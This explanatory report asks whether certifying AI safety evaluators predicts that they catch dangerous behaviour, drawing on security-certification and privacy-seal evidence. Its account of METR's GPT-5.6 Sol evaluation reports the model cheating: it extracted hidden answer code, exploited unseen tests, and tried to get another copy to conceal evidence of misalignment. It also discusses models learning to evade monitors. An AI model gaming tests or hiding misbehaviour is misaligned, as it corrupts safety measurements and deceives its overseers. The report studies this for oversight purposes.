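# Process certification and outcome evidence: how to judge the quality of AI safety evaluators

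## What does certifying an evaluator involve, and what would show that it works?

AI safety evaluators test AI models for dangerous behaviour or check developers' safety claims about them. The problems they look for include harmful capabilities (such as helping someone build a biological weapon), harmful tendencies (such as deceiving the people who run the model), and safeguards that fail when someone tries to get round them. Some evaluators work inside the companies that build the models. Others are third parties, which can be nonprofits, private firms or government institutes.

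Developers, governments and companies that buy AI increasingly rely on third-party evaluators, but many of them have no good way to judge an evaluator's work themselves. Several laws and proposals would therefore have someone certify, register or accredit evaluators. Many other industries handle the same problem through process certification, in which an outside body checks that an organisation follows specified procedures and issues a certificate. The certificate describes how the organisation works, regardless of the results it produces.

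Outcome evidence is a record of what an evaluator found or missed, judged against what was there to find. It can conflict with a certificate. An evaluator might train its staff, secure its data and keep perfect records but still fail to notice that a model is dangerous, while a disorganised evaluator might notice. The main question about certifying evaluators is therefore an empirical one, whether a certificate for an evaluator's processes predicts that it will catch what it is looking for.

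### What an evaluation looks like

METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, published an evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, which apparently lacked the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the unedited text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide and written answers to a questionnaire about risk.

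METR then ran the model on a suite of software tasks to estimate its "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had run on the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In other cases, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about tests it was not supposed to see.

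METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it scored cheating attempts. Counting them as failures, its usual rule, gives about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, well beyond what the tasks can reliably measure. Excluding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded, from other benchmark scores provided by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

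An evaluator with the same tasks and access but less skill at spotting cheating would have reported a very different number, and might never have known why. Anyone relying on the evaluation would most like to know how skilled the evaluator is at this, but that is hard to see from outside.

The terms of the work matter too. METR did the evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published post. METR's understanding was that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Money is less of a problem here, since METR states in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no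 payment for such work, though AI companies give it model access and tokens (free use of their models).

Other evaluations start from the developer's own argument. The newest example is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). Anthropic shared a private version of its August risk report and extensive non-public data with METR. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

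The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are leading AI developers, sorts third-party work by its purpose. An assessor can confirm a developer's own tests and reasoning, test the developer's claims by different methods, or provide expertise that the developer lacks. METR's review of Anthropic's report is mostly confirmation, while its work on GPT-5.6 Sol applied METR's own methods. The Forum also says that few organisations can do this work, that no technical standards exist for testing frontier capabilities, and that methods for accrediting assessors are at an early stage. Anyone who wants to certify an evaluator today therefore has to borrow most of the standards and procedures from other fields.

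### The chain of trust

To get a certificate, a firm hires a certifier, which audits the firm against a published standard and issues the certificate if the firm meets it. An accreditation body checks the certifier. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, writes many of these standards but does not certify anyone.

Each link has its own standard. ISO recommends that certifiers of management systems follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, and the accreditation body that checks them is usually the national one. ANAB, a large American accreditation body, has accredited more than 2,500 organisations in about 80 countries, according to *Difference Between Accreditation and Certification* by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). Accreditation bodies check each other through peer evaluation under another standard, ISO/IEC 17011, according to the International Accreditation Forum (IAF,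 2026). Since 1 January 2026 a new organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, has run the international arrangements in place of IAF and its counterpart for laboratories. *Communication to Regulators about Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated V1.0* (2026), from Australia's laboratory accreditation body, NATA, lists the kinds of body these arrangements cover, which include certifiers, laboratories, and providers of the proficiency tests used to compare laboratories.

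ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the official vocabulary of the field, defines certification as a third party's statement that a product, process, management system or person meets specified requirements. It defines accreditation as a third party's statement that a certifier or laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. The vocabulary uses "attestation" for any statement of this sort, but accountants use the word more narrowly, to mean a formal opinion on an organisation's claims, such as those about its own controls.

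"Third party" also has a fairly strict definition. The checker must be independent of whoever provides the thing being examined and must have no interest in it as a user. An outside consultant who acts on a company's behalf and under its control still counts as a first party. METR is a third party to OpenAI under this definition because OpenAI does not direct its work, but OpenAI's legal right to block some of METR's conclusions shows that independence can be a matter of degree.

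Certifiers do not have to be accredited, and ISO notes that a certifier without accreditation may still be reputable. A buyer who sees a certificate therefore has to look up whether anyone checked the body that issued it.

A more basic limit is that certification can't cover anything the standard leaves out. The accreditation body checks that the certifier audits properly, and the certifier checks that the firm meets the standard. Adding links to this chain, or making them stricter, only makes it more likely that the firm meets the standard. The ISO/IEC vocabulary defines a requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated", so in principle a standard could require an evaluator to find 80% of the problems in a set of test models. A certificate against that standard would provide outcome evidence. The standards that evaluators can show they meet today mostly require other things.

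### What the main instruments examine

ISO/IEC 27001 is the main international standard for information security. A firm that meets it runs a management system in which it identifies threats to its information, chooses controls, assigns responsibility, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. The aim, according to ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), is to preserve the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. The firm must meet all the core clauses, but it decides what the system covers, so a certificate may apply to the whole company or only to a single office or product. The requirements are designed to suit organisations of any type or size. An AI evaluator therefore meets the same standard as a payroll company, and the standard contains nothing about testing AI models.

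SOC 2, which comes from American accountancy, does a similar job outside the ISO chain. An accountant examines a firm's controls under the rules of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and writes a report with a formal opinion. The Journal of Accountancy described SOC 2 as, among other things, a chance for accountants to expand their attestation business. The accounting firm KPMG lists the five categories that an examination can cover: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A report may cover only some of them. The specimen report in Cloud Security Alliance's *Industry Leadership*, for example, applies the criteria for security and availability.

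SOC 2 reports come in two types. As Deloitte explains, for a Type I report the accountant judges whether the firm described its controls, designed them suitably and had them in place on a single date, such as 30 June. For a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period of 6 to 12 months, and describes the tests and their results. Readers can therefore see where the firm deviated from its own rules, which a certificate alone would not show them. These results are a kind of outcome evidence, but about matters such as whether the firm cancelled former employees' passwords on time.

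"Processing integrity" concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately, which is different from checking an evaluator's findings. An evaluator's software could record every score correctly even if the evaluator asks the model the wrong questions.

ISO/IEC 42001 applies the management-system approach to organisations that provide, develop or use AI systems. Its topics include risk management, data protection, data quality, security, ethics, and the validation and verification of algorithms, according to ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), a companion standard (ISO/IEC 42006) with rules for certifiers. Validation is relevant to an evaluator's work, but the standard concerns how an organisation manages its own part in AI. An evaluator could therefore be certified for managing its AI tools responsibly without showing that its tests of other organisations' models are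 any good.

ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing and calibration laboratories, comes closest to covering what a user of evaluations wants to know. The accreditation body assesses the laboratory directly, with no certifier in between. According to NATA's *Demystifying Accreditation and Certification* (2026), certification looks at how well an organisation runs, while accreditation looks at whether it can produce valid technical results. Assessors with expertise in the field examine the laboratory's methods, staff competence, equipment calibration and data quality. Accreditation covers only named activities, such as one particular test. NATA accredits laboratories, so it has an interest in emphasising the difference between accreditation and certification, but the standards also contain this distinction.

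Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory is also expected to compare its results with those of other laboratories where suitable comparisons exist. In a typical comparison, an organiser sends portions of one sample, such as water containing a known amount of lead, to many laboratories and checks how close each result is to the known amount. Accreditation therefore includes some outcome evidence.

AI evaluators can't copy the arrangement directly. Someone would have to supply the equivalent of the water sample, and results from different assessors are already hard to compare because of the lack of technical standards that the Frontier Model Forum describes. A comparison can also mislead if nobody knows the right answer and the organiser uses the participants' average instead, because evaluators who share a blind spot can agree on a wrong answer.

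| Instrument | What the outside party examines | Who issues it | Bearing on whether an evaluator finds dangerous behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Management of information security, within a scope the firm sets | Certifier | None directly |
| SOC 2 Type I | Design of controls over a system, on one date | Accountant | None directly |
| SOC 2 Type II | Design and working of those controls, over 6 to 12 months | Accountant | None directly |
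| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management of the AI that an organisation provides, develops or uses | Certifier | Slight |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Competence in named tests, including comparisons with other laboratories | Accreditation body | Some, if the comparisons use known answers |

ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 cover how an evaluator protects information. This matters because evaluators can hold sensitive material. METR had access to a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI did not offer the public, along with confidential answers about OpenAI's practices, and a thief could do damage with either. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to show that they can handle privileged access before they get it. It rightly lists this "security readiness" separately from methodological rigour and expertise in the risk under study. A security certificate doesn't show whether an evaluator would have noticed that the model was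 cheating, though it might help the evaluator find more if it persuades a developer to grant deeper access.

### Detection rates and false alarms

Two rates describe how well an evaluator finds problems. The detection rate, which medical researchers call sensitivity, is the share of real problems that it finds. The false alarm rate is the share of problem-free cases that it flags. Neither means much alone, because an evaluator could get a perfect detection rate by declaring every model dangerous, or avoid all false alarms by approving every model.

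How much a clean report should reassure its reader depends on the evaluator's detection rate. Suppose one model in ten has a certain dangerous behaviour, and two evaluators both raise false alarms on 10% of safe models. One evaluator catches the behaviour 80% of the time and the other 30%. A clean report from the better evaluator lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to about 2%, while one from the weaker evaluator lowers it only to about 8%. The two reports could look identical, even though the weaker evaluator's provides very little evidence that the model is safe.

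A regulator or buyer needs a visible signal to tell good evaluators from weak ones. A signal's strength is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the signal appears among good evaluators than among weak ones. A signal with a ratio of 1 is worthless because both groups show it equally often. Multiplying the initial odds that an evaluator is good by the ratio gives the odds after seeing the signal.

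Suppose that 40% of evaluators are good, meaning that they catch 80% of problems, and that 60% are weak and catch 30%. If 90% of the good evaluators and 60% of the weak ones hold a certificate, the likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 60, or 1.5. The odds that a randomly chosen evaluator is good start at 40 to 60, or 2 to 3, and multiplying them by 1.5 gives even odds. Learning that an evaluator is certified therefore raises the chance that it is good from 40% to 50%.

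The same evaluator could also take a planted test, in which the organiser hides known problems and checks which ones the evaluator finds. An evaluator with an 80% detection rate would find exactly 8 of 10 problems about 30% of the time, while one with a 30% detection rate would do so about 0.14% of the time. A score of 8 therefore has a likelihood ratio of just over 200 and raises the chance that the evaluator is good to about 99%.

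| Hypothetical signal | Frequency among good evaluators | Frequency among weak evaluators | Likelihood ratio | Chance the evaluator is good (40% before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the certificate | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 50% |
| Lacks the certificate | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 14% |
| Catches 8 of 10 planted problems | 30% | 0.14% | about 209 | 99% |
| Catches 5 of 10 planted problems | 2.6% | 10% | about 0.26 | 15% |

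These numbers are invented, but they show that the strength of a certificate depends mainly on how many weak evaluators get one. If every good evaluator in the example held the certificate and 60% of the weak ones did too, holding it would raise an evaluator's chance of being good to only 53%. To raise that chance to 80%, the certificate would have to be six times as common among good evaluators as among weak ones. If 90% of the good ones had it, for example, no more than 15% of the weak ones could. A certificate that most diligent applicants can earn with enough paperwork is unlikely to be that selective.

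The example also shows that lacking a certificate can be more informative than having one. When nearly all good evaluators are certified, a buyer has reason to ask why a candidate isn't. The buyer might reasonably use certification to shorten a long list of candidates, then ignore it when choosing among those left.

The 99% figure depends heavily on the assumption that only two kinds of evaluator exist, far apart in quality. Real ones would presumably fall anywhere along the scale. Without that assumption, a sample of 10 is too small to pin down the true detection rate. A score of 8 gives a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 97%, which includes both superb evaluators and ones that miss more than half of what is there. A middling evaluator with a true rate of 60% would score 8 or better about one time in six, and a good one with a true rate of 80% would score 6 or worse about one time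 in eight.

Ten planted problems are therefore enough to distinguish excellent evaluators from very poor ones, but not to rank evaluators of similar skill. If an evaluator catches 80 out of 100, the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%. But a hundred well-hidden problems take much more work to build than ten, and the result still holds only for problems like the planted ones.

### Picking good evaluators or making them better

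The claim that certification "works" can mean two different things. One is selection, where certified evaluators are better than uncertified ones, so the certificate helps to pick out the good ones. The other is improvement, where the work of getting certified makes an evaluator better than it was before. A certificate can do either one without the other.

A certificate could help buyers find better evaluators even if certification improves none of them. This would happen if large, well-funded evaluators catch more problems because they can hire better people, and hold more certificates because they can afford the auditors. Alternatively, the audit might push every applicant to fix a few bad habits, but if good and weak evaluators all apply and pass, buyers can't use the certificate to tell them apart.

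The likelihood ratio measures only how well certification selects good evaluators. To estimate it, a researcher could give certified and uncertified evaluators the same models with known problems and compare what they find. That comparison would not show whether certification improves evaluators, because the certified group may already have been better. To measure improvement, the researcher needs to know how the same evaluators would have done without certification. One good way is to randomly choose which applicants go through certification first, then test all the applicants after that group finishes and before the rest start.

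A company choosing an evaluator for next month needs the certificate to identify good evaluators and has no reason to care how they became good. A legislature that wants to make certification compulsory has much more need for it to improve evaluators, because a compulsory certificate tends to stop distinguishing good evaluators from weak ones. If every evaluator must hold the certificate to stay in business, and every weak one manages to get it, the likelihood ratio falls to 1. In the hypothetical market, a certified evaluator would be back to a 40% chance of being good.

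Such a law could still be worthwhile. The evaluators in the example catch 50% of problems on average. If preparing for certification raised the weak ones from 30% to 40%, the average would rise to 56%, even though the certificate would no longer distinguish strong evaluators from weak ones. The law could also drive out weak evaluators who fail certification. A study showing that certified firms do better in a voluntary market would not be evidence for either effect, though it could easily be cited as such.

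### Why misses are hard to count

All of this assumes that somebody can measure an evaluator's detection rate, which is the share of existing problems that the evaluator finds. In ordinary work almost nobody can. Evaluators can count the problems they find, but they don't know the total because a problem that nobody finds leaves no record. An evaluator that misses many problems can therefore have the same clean files as one that had none to find.

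METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol has this difficulty. METR reported the cheating it detected. If the model also cheated in ways METR did not notice, METR counted those attempts as legitimate successes in its 11.3-hour estimate, and nothing in the data would identify them.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI's monitoring was catching cheating and concealment, it would probably also catch something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. METR added that it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. The worry seems better founded than the reassurance, since catching misbehaviour that a model does little to hide is weak evidence about misbehaviour that it hides well. METR itself noted an incident in which the model tried to instruct another copy to conceal evidence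 of misalignment. METR also thought that a traditional evaluation before release could not settle the matter, because settling it would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

This makes a falling count of problems very hard to interpret, because the models may have become safer, the evaluators worse, or the models better at hiding problems. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that even expert teams may miss new ways around a model's safeguards, and that the most dangerous ones may be found only after release, when many more people are looking for them. It also lists treating the absence of evidence as evidence of absence among the common mistakes in safety arguments. A clean report is some evidence of absence, but how strong it is depends on the evaluator's detection rate, which nobody knows.

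Some missed problems surface later, through an accident, a user's complaint or a second evaluator who looks at the same model. These cases are valuable but biased, because they over-represent problems that cause visible trouble and models that many people examine. An evaluator with obscure clients may have a spotless record because nobody rechecked its work. Calculating the share of problems an evaluator missed requires the total number present, which is fully known only when someone planted them on purpose.

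## Do firms certified to ISO 27001 or SOC 2 suffer fewer breaches?

Information security is probably the easiest field in which to test whether process certification predicts results. Tens of thousands of organisations hold certificates, and many breaches become public. The certified procedures exist to prevent breaches, in which someone steals, leaks or corrupts information that a firm should protect. A good study would compare certified firms with uncertified ones of similar size, in similar industries and with data equally attractive to attackers. It would also have to account for self-selection, because firms usually choose whether to get certified.

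No adequate study appears to have tested whether firms certified to ISO 27001 or SOC 2 suffer fewer breaches. The direct evidence consists of one small survey, several well-known failures, and some favourable figures from organisations with a stake in certification. Better studies exist on the related questions of whether security controls prevent incidents and whether closer auditing does.

### The nearest thing to a comparison

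Mirtsch (2023), in *Adoption of the Information Security Management System Standard ISO/IEC 27001*, came closest to answering this question with an online survey of German organisations. Of 180 usable responses, 53 came from organisations that had adopted the standard, and 20 of those were certified. Mirtsch asked whether an incident had ever affected the confidentiality, integrity or availability of important information.

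In Mirtsch's table, adopters reported incidents more often than other respondents, although Mirtsch concludes in the text that adopters had fewer breaches. Sixteen of the 53 adopters (30%) reported an incident, compared with 44 of all 180 respondents (24%) and 28 of the 127 other respondents (22%). Many adopters did not know or did not answer. Among organisations that gave a clear yes or no, the rates were 47% for adopters and 28% for the others.

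These figures don't show that ISO 27001 causes breaches. Adopters were somewhat larger than the other respondents, and large organisations attract more attacks. Some may have adopted the standard because of a breach, or may notice more incidents because they monitor their systems better. Mirtsch also does not separate the 20 certified organisations from the 33 that followed the standard without a certificate, so the survey can't show whether certification makes a difference. *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard*, a June 2026 paper by Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen, nonetheless reports that Mirtsch found fewer breaches at certified organisations.

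Other studies don't settle whether certified firms suffer fewer breaches. Pandey's student thesis compares certified and uncertified organisations among 40 major breaches, but because every organisation in the sample was breached, it can't show how often either group suffers a breach. A 2022 study of Norwegian electricity grid operators found mixed results on whether ISO 27001 certification improved their technical security. There doesn't appear to be even a survey like Mirtsch's for SOC 2.

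### Breaches at certified firms

The best-known failure is the 2017 breach of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, which exposed the personal data of about 148 million people. Equifax held an ISO 27001 certificate at the time, according to Danylak, Lins and Sunyaev in *The Role of Employees’ Threat Appraisal in Security Certification Compliance*. The standard's control A.12.6.1 required the company to watch for newly discovered weaknesses in its software and deal with them, but employees failed to patch a known one. Subsidiaries also relied on the certificate instead of doing proper security reviews of their own, so it may have made matters worse.

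It is unclear which parts of Equifax the certificate covered. If it left out the system the attackers entered, the certifier never had to check that system, and the mistake was reading too much into the certificate. If it covered that system, either the certifier missed poor patching or Equifax let its practices slip between audits.

Scope also matters in recent breaches in South Korea, where many companies hold a certificate called ISMS-P, which is modelled on ISO 27001 and its companion standard (Shin & Kim, *South Korea to Overhaul ISMS/ISMS-P Certification Framework*, 2026). A breach at the online retailer Coupang affected 33.7 million customers (Asia Business Daily, *Get-Out-of-Fines?*, 2025), and its certificate covered the whole of "Coupang services". SK Telecom, which was also breached, had a certificate only for customer services such as its membership scheme. KT's certificate covered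 only some of its IT services, and the privacy regulator, PIPC, found malware on 38 of its servers, including a backdoor that gets past firewalls. Coupang is therefore the strongest evidence of the three against the certificate, because a narrow scope can't explain its breach.

Cases like these show that certified firms can fail badly, but not how often. More than 70,000 organisations hold ISO 27001 certificates, according to Danylak and colleagues. About 1.2% of American listed companies have a publicly reported breach in a given year, according to data described below. If that rate applied to all 70,000 organisations and certification cut it by three quarters, about 210 of them would still have a reported breach each year. Someone could therefore compile a long list of such cases even if certification worked extremely well.

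In South Korea, Asia Business Daily reported that 27 of 263 certified companies, about 10%, had experienced breaches. Nobody seems to have made the same count for similar companies without the certificate, so it is unclear whether certified companies suffer fewer breaches.

The government's response will make later counts harder to interpret. No company had lost its certificate by early December 2025, and holding one could reduce a fine for violating the privacy law by up to half. Later that month the government announced that it would revoke certificates for serious violations such as leaking the data of more than 10 million people, according to Asia Business Daily's *ISMS-P Certification to Be Revoked for Repeated or Major Personal Data Breaches*. This seems sensible, but it removes the companies with the worst failures from the certified list. Later comparisons of current certificate holders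 with other companies will therefore favor the certified ones, even if certification prevented nothing. A fair comparison would have to count a company as certified if it held a certificate on the day of its breach.

### Favourable claims

PECB, a company that sells ISO 27001 certification and training, looked at large breaches from 2014 and 2015 and reported that none of the breached companies held a certificate at the time. This is weak evidence that certification prevents breaches, because few companies anywhere held one. There were 22,349 certified companies in 2013 and 1,623 more in 2014, according to PECB.

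Suppose 5% of the companies large enough to suffer a newsworthy breach were certified, and certification had no effect on breaches. A list of 20 breaches would contain no certified company about 36% of the time. If only 2% were certified, the figure would be about two thirds. PECB also says that the breached companies had implemented the standard improperly or not at all. If a breach counts as proof of poor implementation, no breach could be evidence against the standard.

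HITRUST, an American organisation that runs its own security certification, publishes breach rates for its certificate holders. This is better than PECB's approach because it measures how many of all certificate holders had a breach. But HITRUST benefits from reporting a low rate, and the rate means little unless it is compared with the rate at similar companies that lack the certificate. Both rates must also count the same events. A rate that counts only breaches of the certified system will look low next to one that counts breaches anywhere in a company.

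Organisations certified under Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme, make fewer insurance claims, according to data cited by the scheme's supporters. Insurers have more reason than certifiers to count accurately, because they lose money if they misjudge a customer's risk. But organisations that volunteer for a security scheme are probably more careful to begin with, and claims leave out incidents that a policy doesn't cover or a customer never reports. The figures may therefore help insurers predict claims without showing that the scheme prevents attacks.

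The claim for Cyber Essentials is still the most plausible of the three because the scheme requires a short list of specific precautions. Such a list is easier to check, and independent evidence supports some of the precautions. *The stock market impact of information security investments* (Malliouris and Simpson, 2019) lists five kinds of technical control: firewalls, secure configuration, access control, malware protection and patching. Organisations must renew the certificate every year, and for the "Plus" version a certification body verifies the controls. ISO 27001 is broader, but it leaves a firm more freedom to decide which controls it needs.

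### What share prices can show

Several researchers have used share prices to estimate the value of certification. They estimate how a company's shares would normally have moved in the few days after it was certified, and treat any difference from the actual movement as the effect of the news. Malliouris and Simpson did this for 145 Cyber Essentials certificates, after which share prices rose, and 76 ISO 27001 certificates, after which they fell.

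Earlier results on how share prices respond to ISO 27001 certification conflict. Özmen and colleagues describe two small studies, of 32 and 25 firms, that found no significant gain, and a larger one, of 111 American announcements, that found a positive reaction. Malliouris and Simpson put the average gain in the larger study at 0.72% over two days.

Even if share prices responded consistently to certification, that would show only what investors believed about future profits. Many British government departments require Cyber Essentials certification from their suppliers, so a company's share price could rise because it can now bid for more contracts. The price could fall because investors expect costly security work or suspect that the company is responding to an undisclosed breach. Investors also know very little about the company's actual security, and the certificate is supposed to provide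 that information.

### Controls that reduce incidents

Firms often tighten their security after an attack, so a simple comparison tends to make security measures look harmful. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using an official Israeli survey from 2020 and 2021. The government sent it to 2,500 private businesses with more than 10 employees. The law required them to answer, and 2,020 did. The survey asked which of 20 security precautions each firm used and whether it had had to handle a cyber attack in the past 12 months.

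The study focused on six precautions that are fairly easy to adopt: strong passwords, prompt updates, two-factor authentication, malware detection, encryption, and using only software that its maker still supports. In the raw data, firms that took more precautions were more likely to have an incident, by about 2 percentage points for each extra precaution.

To separate cause from effect, the researchers used an instrumental variable, a factor that changes how many precautions a firm takes but is otherwise unrelated to whether it suffers an incident. They chose a firm's answer to a question about security guidance the government issued in 2017. Of the 993 firms that knew about the guidance, 384 said they had fully implemented it. The researchers treated this answer as a sign of vigilance and assumed that vigilant firms had mostly adopted their precautions before the 12 months in question.

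About 42% of the firms that had implemented the guidance had an incident, against 49% of the others. After adjustment for size, industry and use of the internet, the gap was about 5.8 percentage points. The implementers were also 15.4 points more likely to use all six basic precautions. If the precautions explain the whole gap in incidents, adopting all six must cut a firm's yearly chance of an incident by 5.8 divided by 0.154, or about 38 points. For large, high-revenue firms that use cloud services and sell online, that would be a fall from 80% to 42%. A separate estimate for the full list suggests that going from 13 precautions to 18 cuts the chance from 81% to 58%.

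The estimated effects are large but imprecise. The p-value was 0.09, and the 95% confidence interval for the six precautions runs from a reduction of about 81 points to an increase of about 5. The survey also relied on firms' own reports, and an "incident" could be an attack that the security team stopped.

A more serious doubt is whether vigilance helps only through the listed precautions, as Gandal and colleagues assume. Among firms that used all six, 47% of those that had implemented the guidance had an incident, compared with 65% of those that had not. They attribute this difference to timing, since the second group probably includes many firms that added precautions after an attack. But vigilant firms may also have better staff or respond faster to warnings, in which case the calculation wrongly credits those benefits to the six precautions. They acknowledge that some firms may have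 implemented the guidance because of an attack, but they expect this to make their estimate too low.

The study is some evidence that basic controls prevent incidents, which supports the value of any certificate that reliably shows a firm has those controls. It does not show that certificates are reliable in this way, because the firms reported their own precautions and the study did not compare certified firms with uncertified ones.

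### Auditors who look harder

Liu (2023), in *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches*, asked whether better financial audits also reduce data breaches. They might, because accountants who audit a listed company's finances also test some of its computer controls, such as who can get into the systems that store transactions. These systems often share infrastructure with customer and employee data.

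American companies with better auditors had fewer breaches, but companies choose their auditors, so Liu looked for improvements in auditing that the companies had not chosen. The first came from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a regulator that inspects audit firms. The board first inspected different auditors in different years, so Liu could compare clients of auditors it had already inspected with clients of those it had not. After an inspection, the yearly chance of a breach at the auditor's clients fell by 0.4 percentage points, or about 20%.

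The second improvement came from auditors' experience with breaches. When one client has a breach, the auditor may learn from it and warn the others. Liu tracked the auditor's clients in other states, because companies near the breached one might have learned from it directly. The out-of-state clients' chance of a breach fell by 0.7 percentage points, or about 40%, though the benefit took at least two years to appear.

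The result for inspections is fairly weak. It is statistically significant only at the loose 10% level, it comes mainly from small auditors, and breaches had begun to fall in the period before the inspection. The data also include only breaches that somebody discovered and reported. Liu checked the descriptive results against consumers' identity-theft complaints to the government, and they held up, but the two main tests still have this problem.

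Every company in the study had an audit, but some auditors had looked more carefully than others, and an outsider could not easily see this from the audit opinion. If Liu is right, two firms can hold the same assurance and face quite different risks because one was audited more carefully. The study also suggests that inspecting the auditors can help. SOC 2 reports come from the same profession, so their value presumably varies in the same way.

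### A seal that pointed the wrong way

The clearest comparison of certified and uncertified organisations concerns privacy seals for websites. Websites paid TRUSTe, the best-known American issuer, to display its seal, which was meant to reassure visitors about how the site would treat their information. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) matched TRUSTe's membership list from January 2006 against about half a million of the web's most popular sites.

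To judge the sites, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software automatically visited websites, entered a unique email address in each web form, and counted the junk mail that followed. The software also installed programs from the sites on virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board and disclosed this.

| Seal | Untrustworthy among certified sites | Untrustworthy among the rest |
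|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 50 of 924 (5.4%) | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine | 3 of 287 (1.0%) | 2.5% |

A site with the TRUSTe seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as a site without it. TRUSTe had certified 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so the seal's likelihood ratio for trustworthiness was about 0.45, and seeing it should have made a visitor trust the site less. The result held when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with downloads or email forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

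Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which the worst candidates have the most reason to apply. A dubious site gains more from a seal than a famous one, and TRUSTe relied largely on applicants' descriptions of their own practices. It also earned fees only from the sites it certified. The problem seems to have grown with the programme. None of TRUSTe's 28 members was untrustworthy in January 1998, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. However, Edelman had to judge the early members by their later behaviour.

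BBBOnLine, a rival seal, was harder to get. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, which had its own requirements, and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only three of its members' sites were bad, a lower rate than average. This is weak evidence, because three or fewer would have turned up about 7% of the time if members were no better than other sites. Edelman writes that the good result also holds among sites with downloads or email forms, but the table for those sites shows a negative estimate, which is not statistically significant either. The stricter process was also slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applications, and it later stopped accepting new applicants.

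TRUSTe (2006) replied to an early version of the study. It said 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and every certified site had to change something first. It noted that two of the four bad sites Edelman had named were no longer in the programme, and that a third was on its public list only because of a database error. It also objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes erred on the side of calling sites untrustworthy.

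Edelman replied in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that the two sites that had left had held the seal for at least 8 and 13 months, respectively, while behaving badly. Sites from the same family as the third had been on TRUSTe's list for 17 months or longer.

TRUSTe's objection about SiteAdvisor is partly valid, because a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Some of the 50 bad sites may therefore have met the standard. But TRUSTe was defending how well it applied its own rules, while Edelman's study measured whether the seal predicted what visitors cared about, which is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust a site.

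The claim that every site had to change something is also compatible with Edelman's result. TRUSTe may have improved each of its members a little while attracting applicants that were much worse than average. In that case, certification would have improved privacy somewhat, but the seal would have misled anyone who used it to choose a website.

### From breaches to missed dangerous behaviour

Breaches are in some ways a useful stand-in for an AI evaluator's misses. An organisation's procedures are supposed to prevent both, and both can stay hidden for a long time. In both cases, the organisations that seek certificates may also differ from those that don't. Evidence on breaches can therefore show how certification goes wrong through narrow scope, weak checking or the wrong applicants.

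Breach rates probably overstate how well ISO 27001 and SOC 2 certificates predict an evaluator's ability to find problems in AI models, because both certificates are about security. If researchers can't show that the certificates predict better security, there is even less reason to expect them to predict skill at testing AI models.

Security also has basic precautions that a certifier can check for, such as installing updates promptly and using two-factor authentication. The Israeli study gives some reason to think that these precautions help. AI evaluation has no equally well-established list of precautions.

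A data breach may come to light when thieves sell or publish the stolen data, or when regulators make the company report the loss, whereas an evaluator's misses often leave no record. Breach counts are still an imperfect measure of security, because they depend partly on how many attackers target a firm. A bank with good security may suffer more breaches than a bakery with poor security.

An AI evaluator also differs from Equifax and Coupang, which were under inspection, because its job is to inspect others. Its closest counterparts in this evidence are the auditors in Liu's study and the issuers of the two privacy seals. They checked companies and websites, and researchers could compare their judgments with what happened there later.

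## How does certification turn into compliance theatre?

Certification becomes compliance theatre when it produces compliance documents without the safety they are supposed to show. Fraud can cause this, but sociologists have argued since the 1970s that honest organisations can drift into it too.

### Rules for show and rules that don't work

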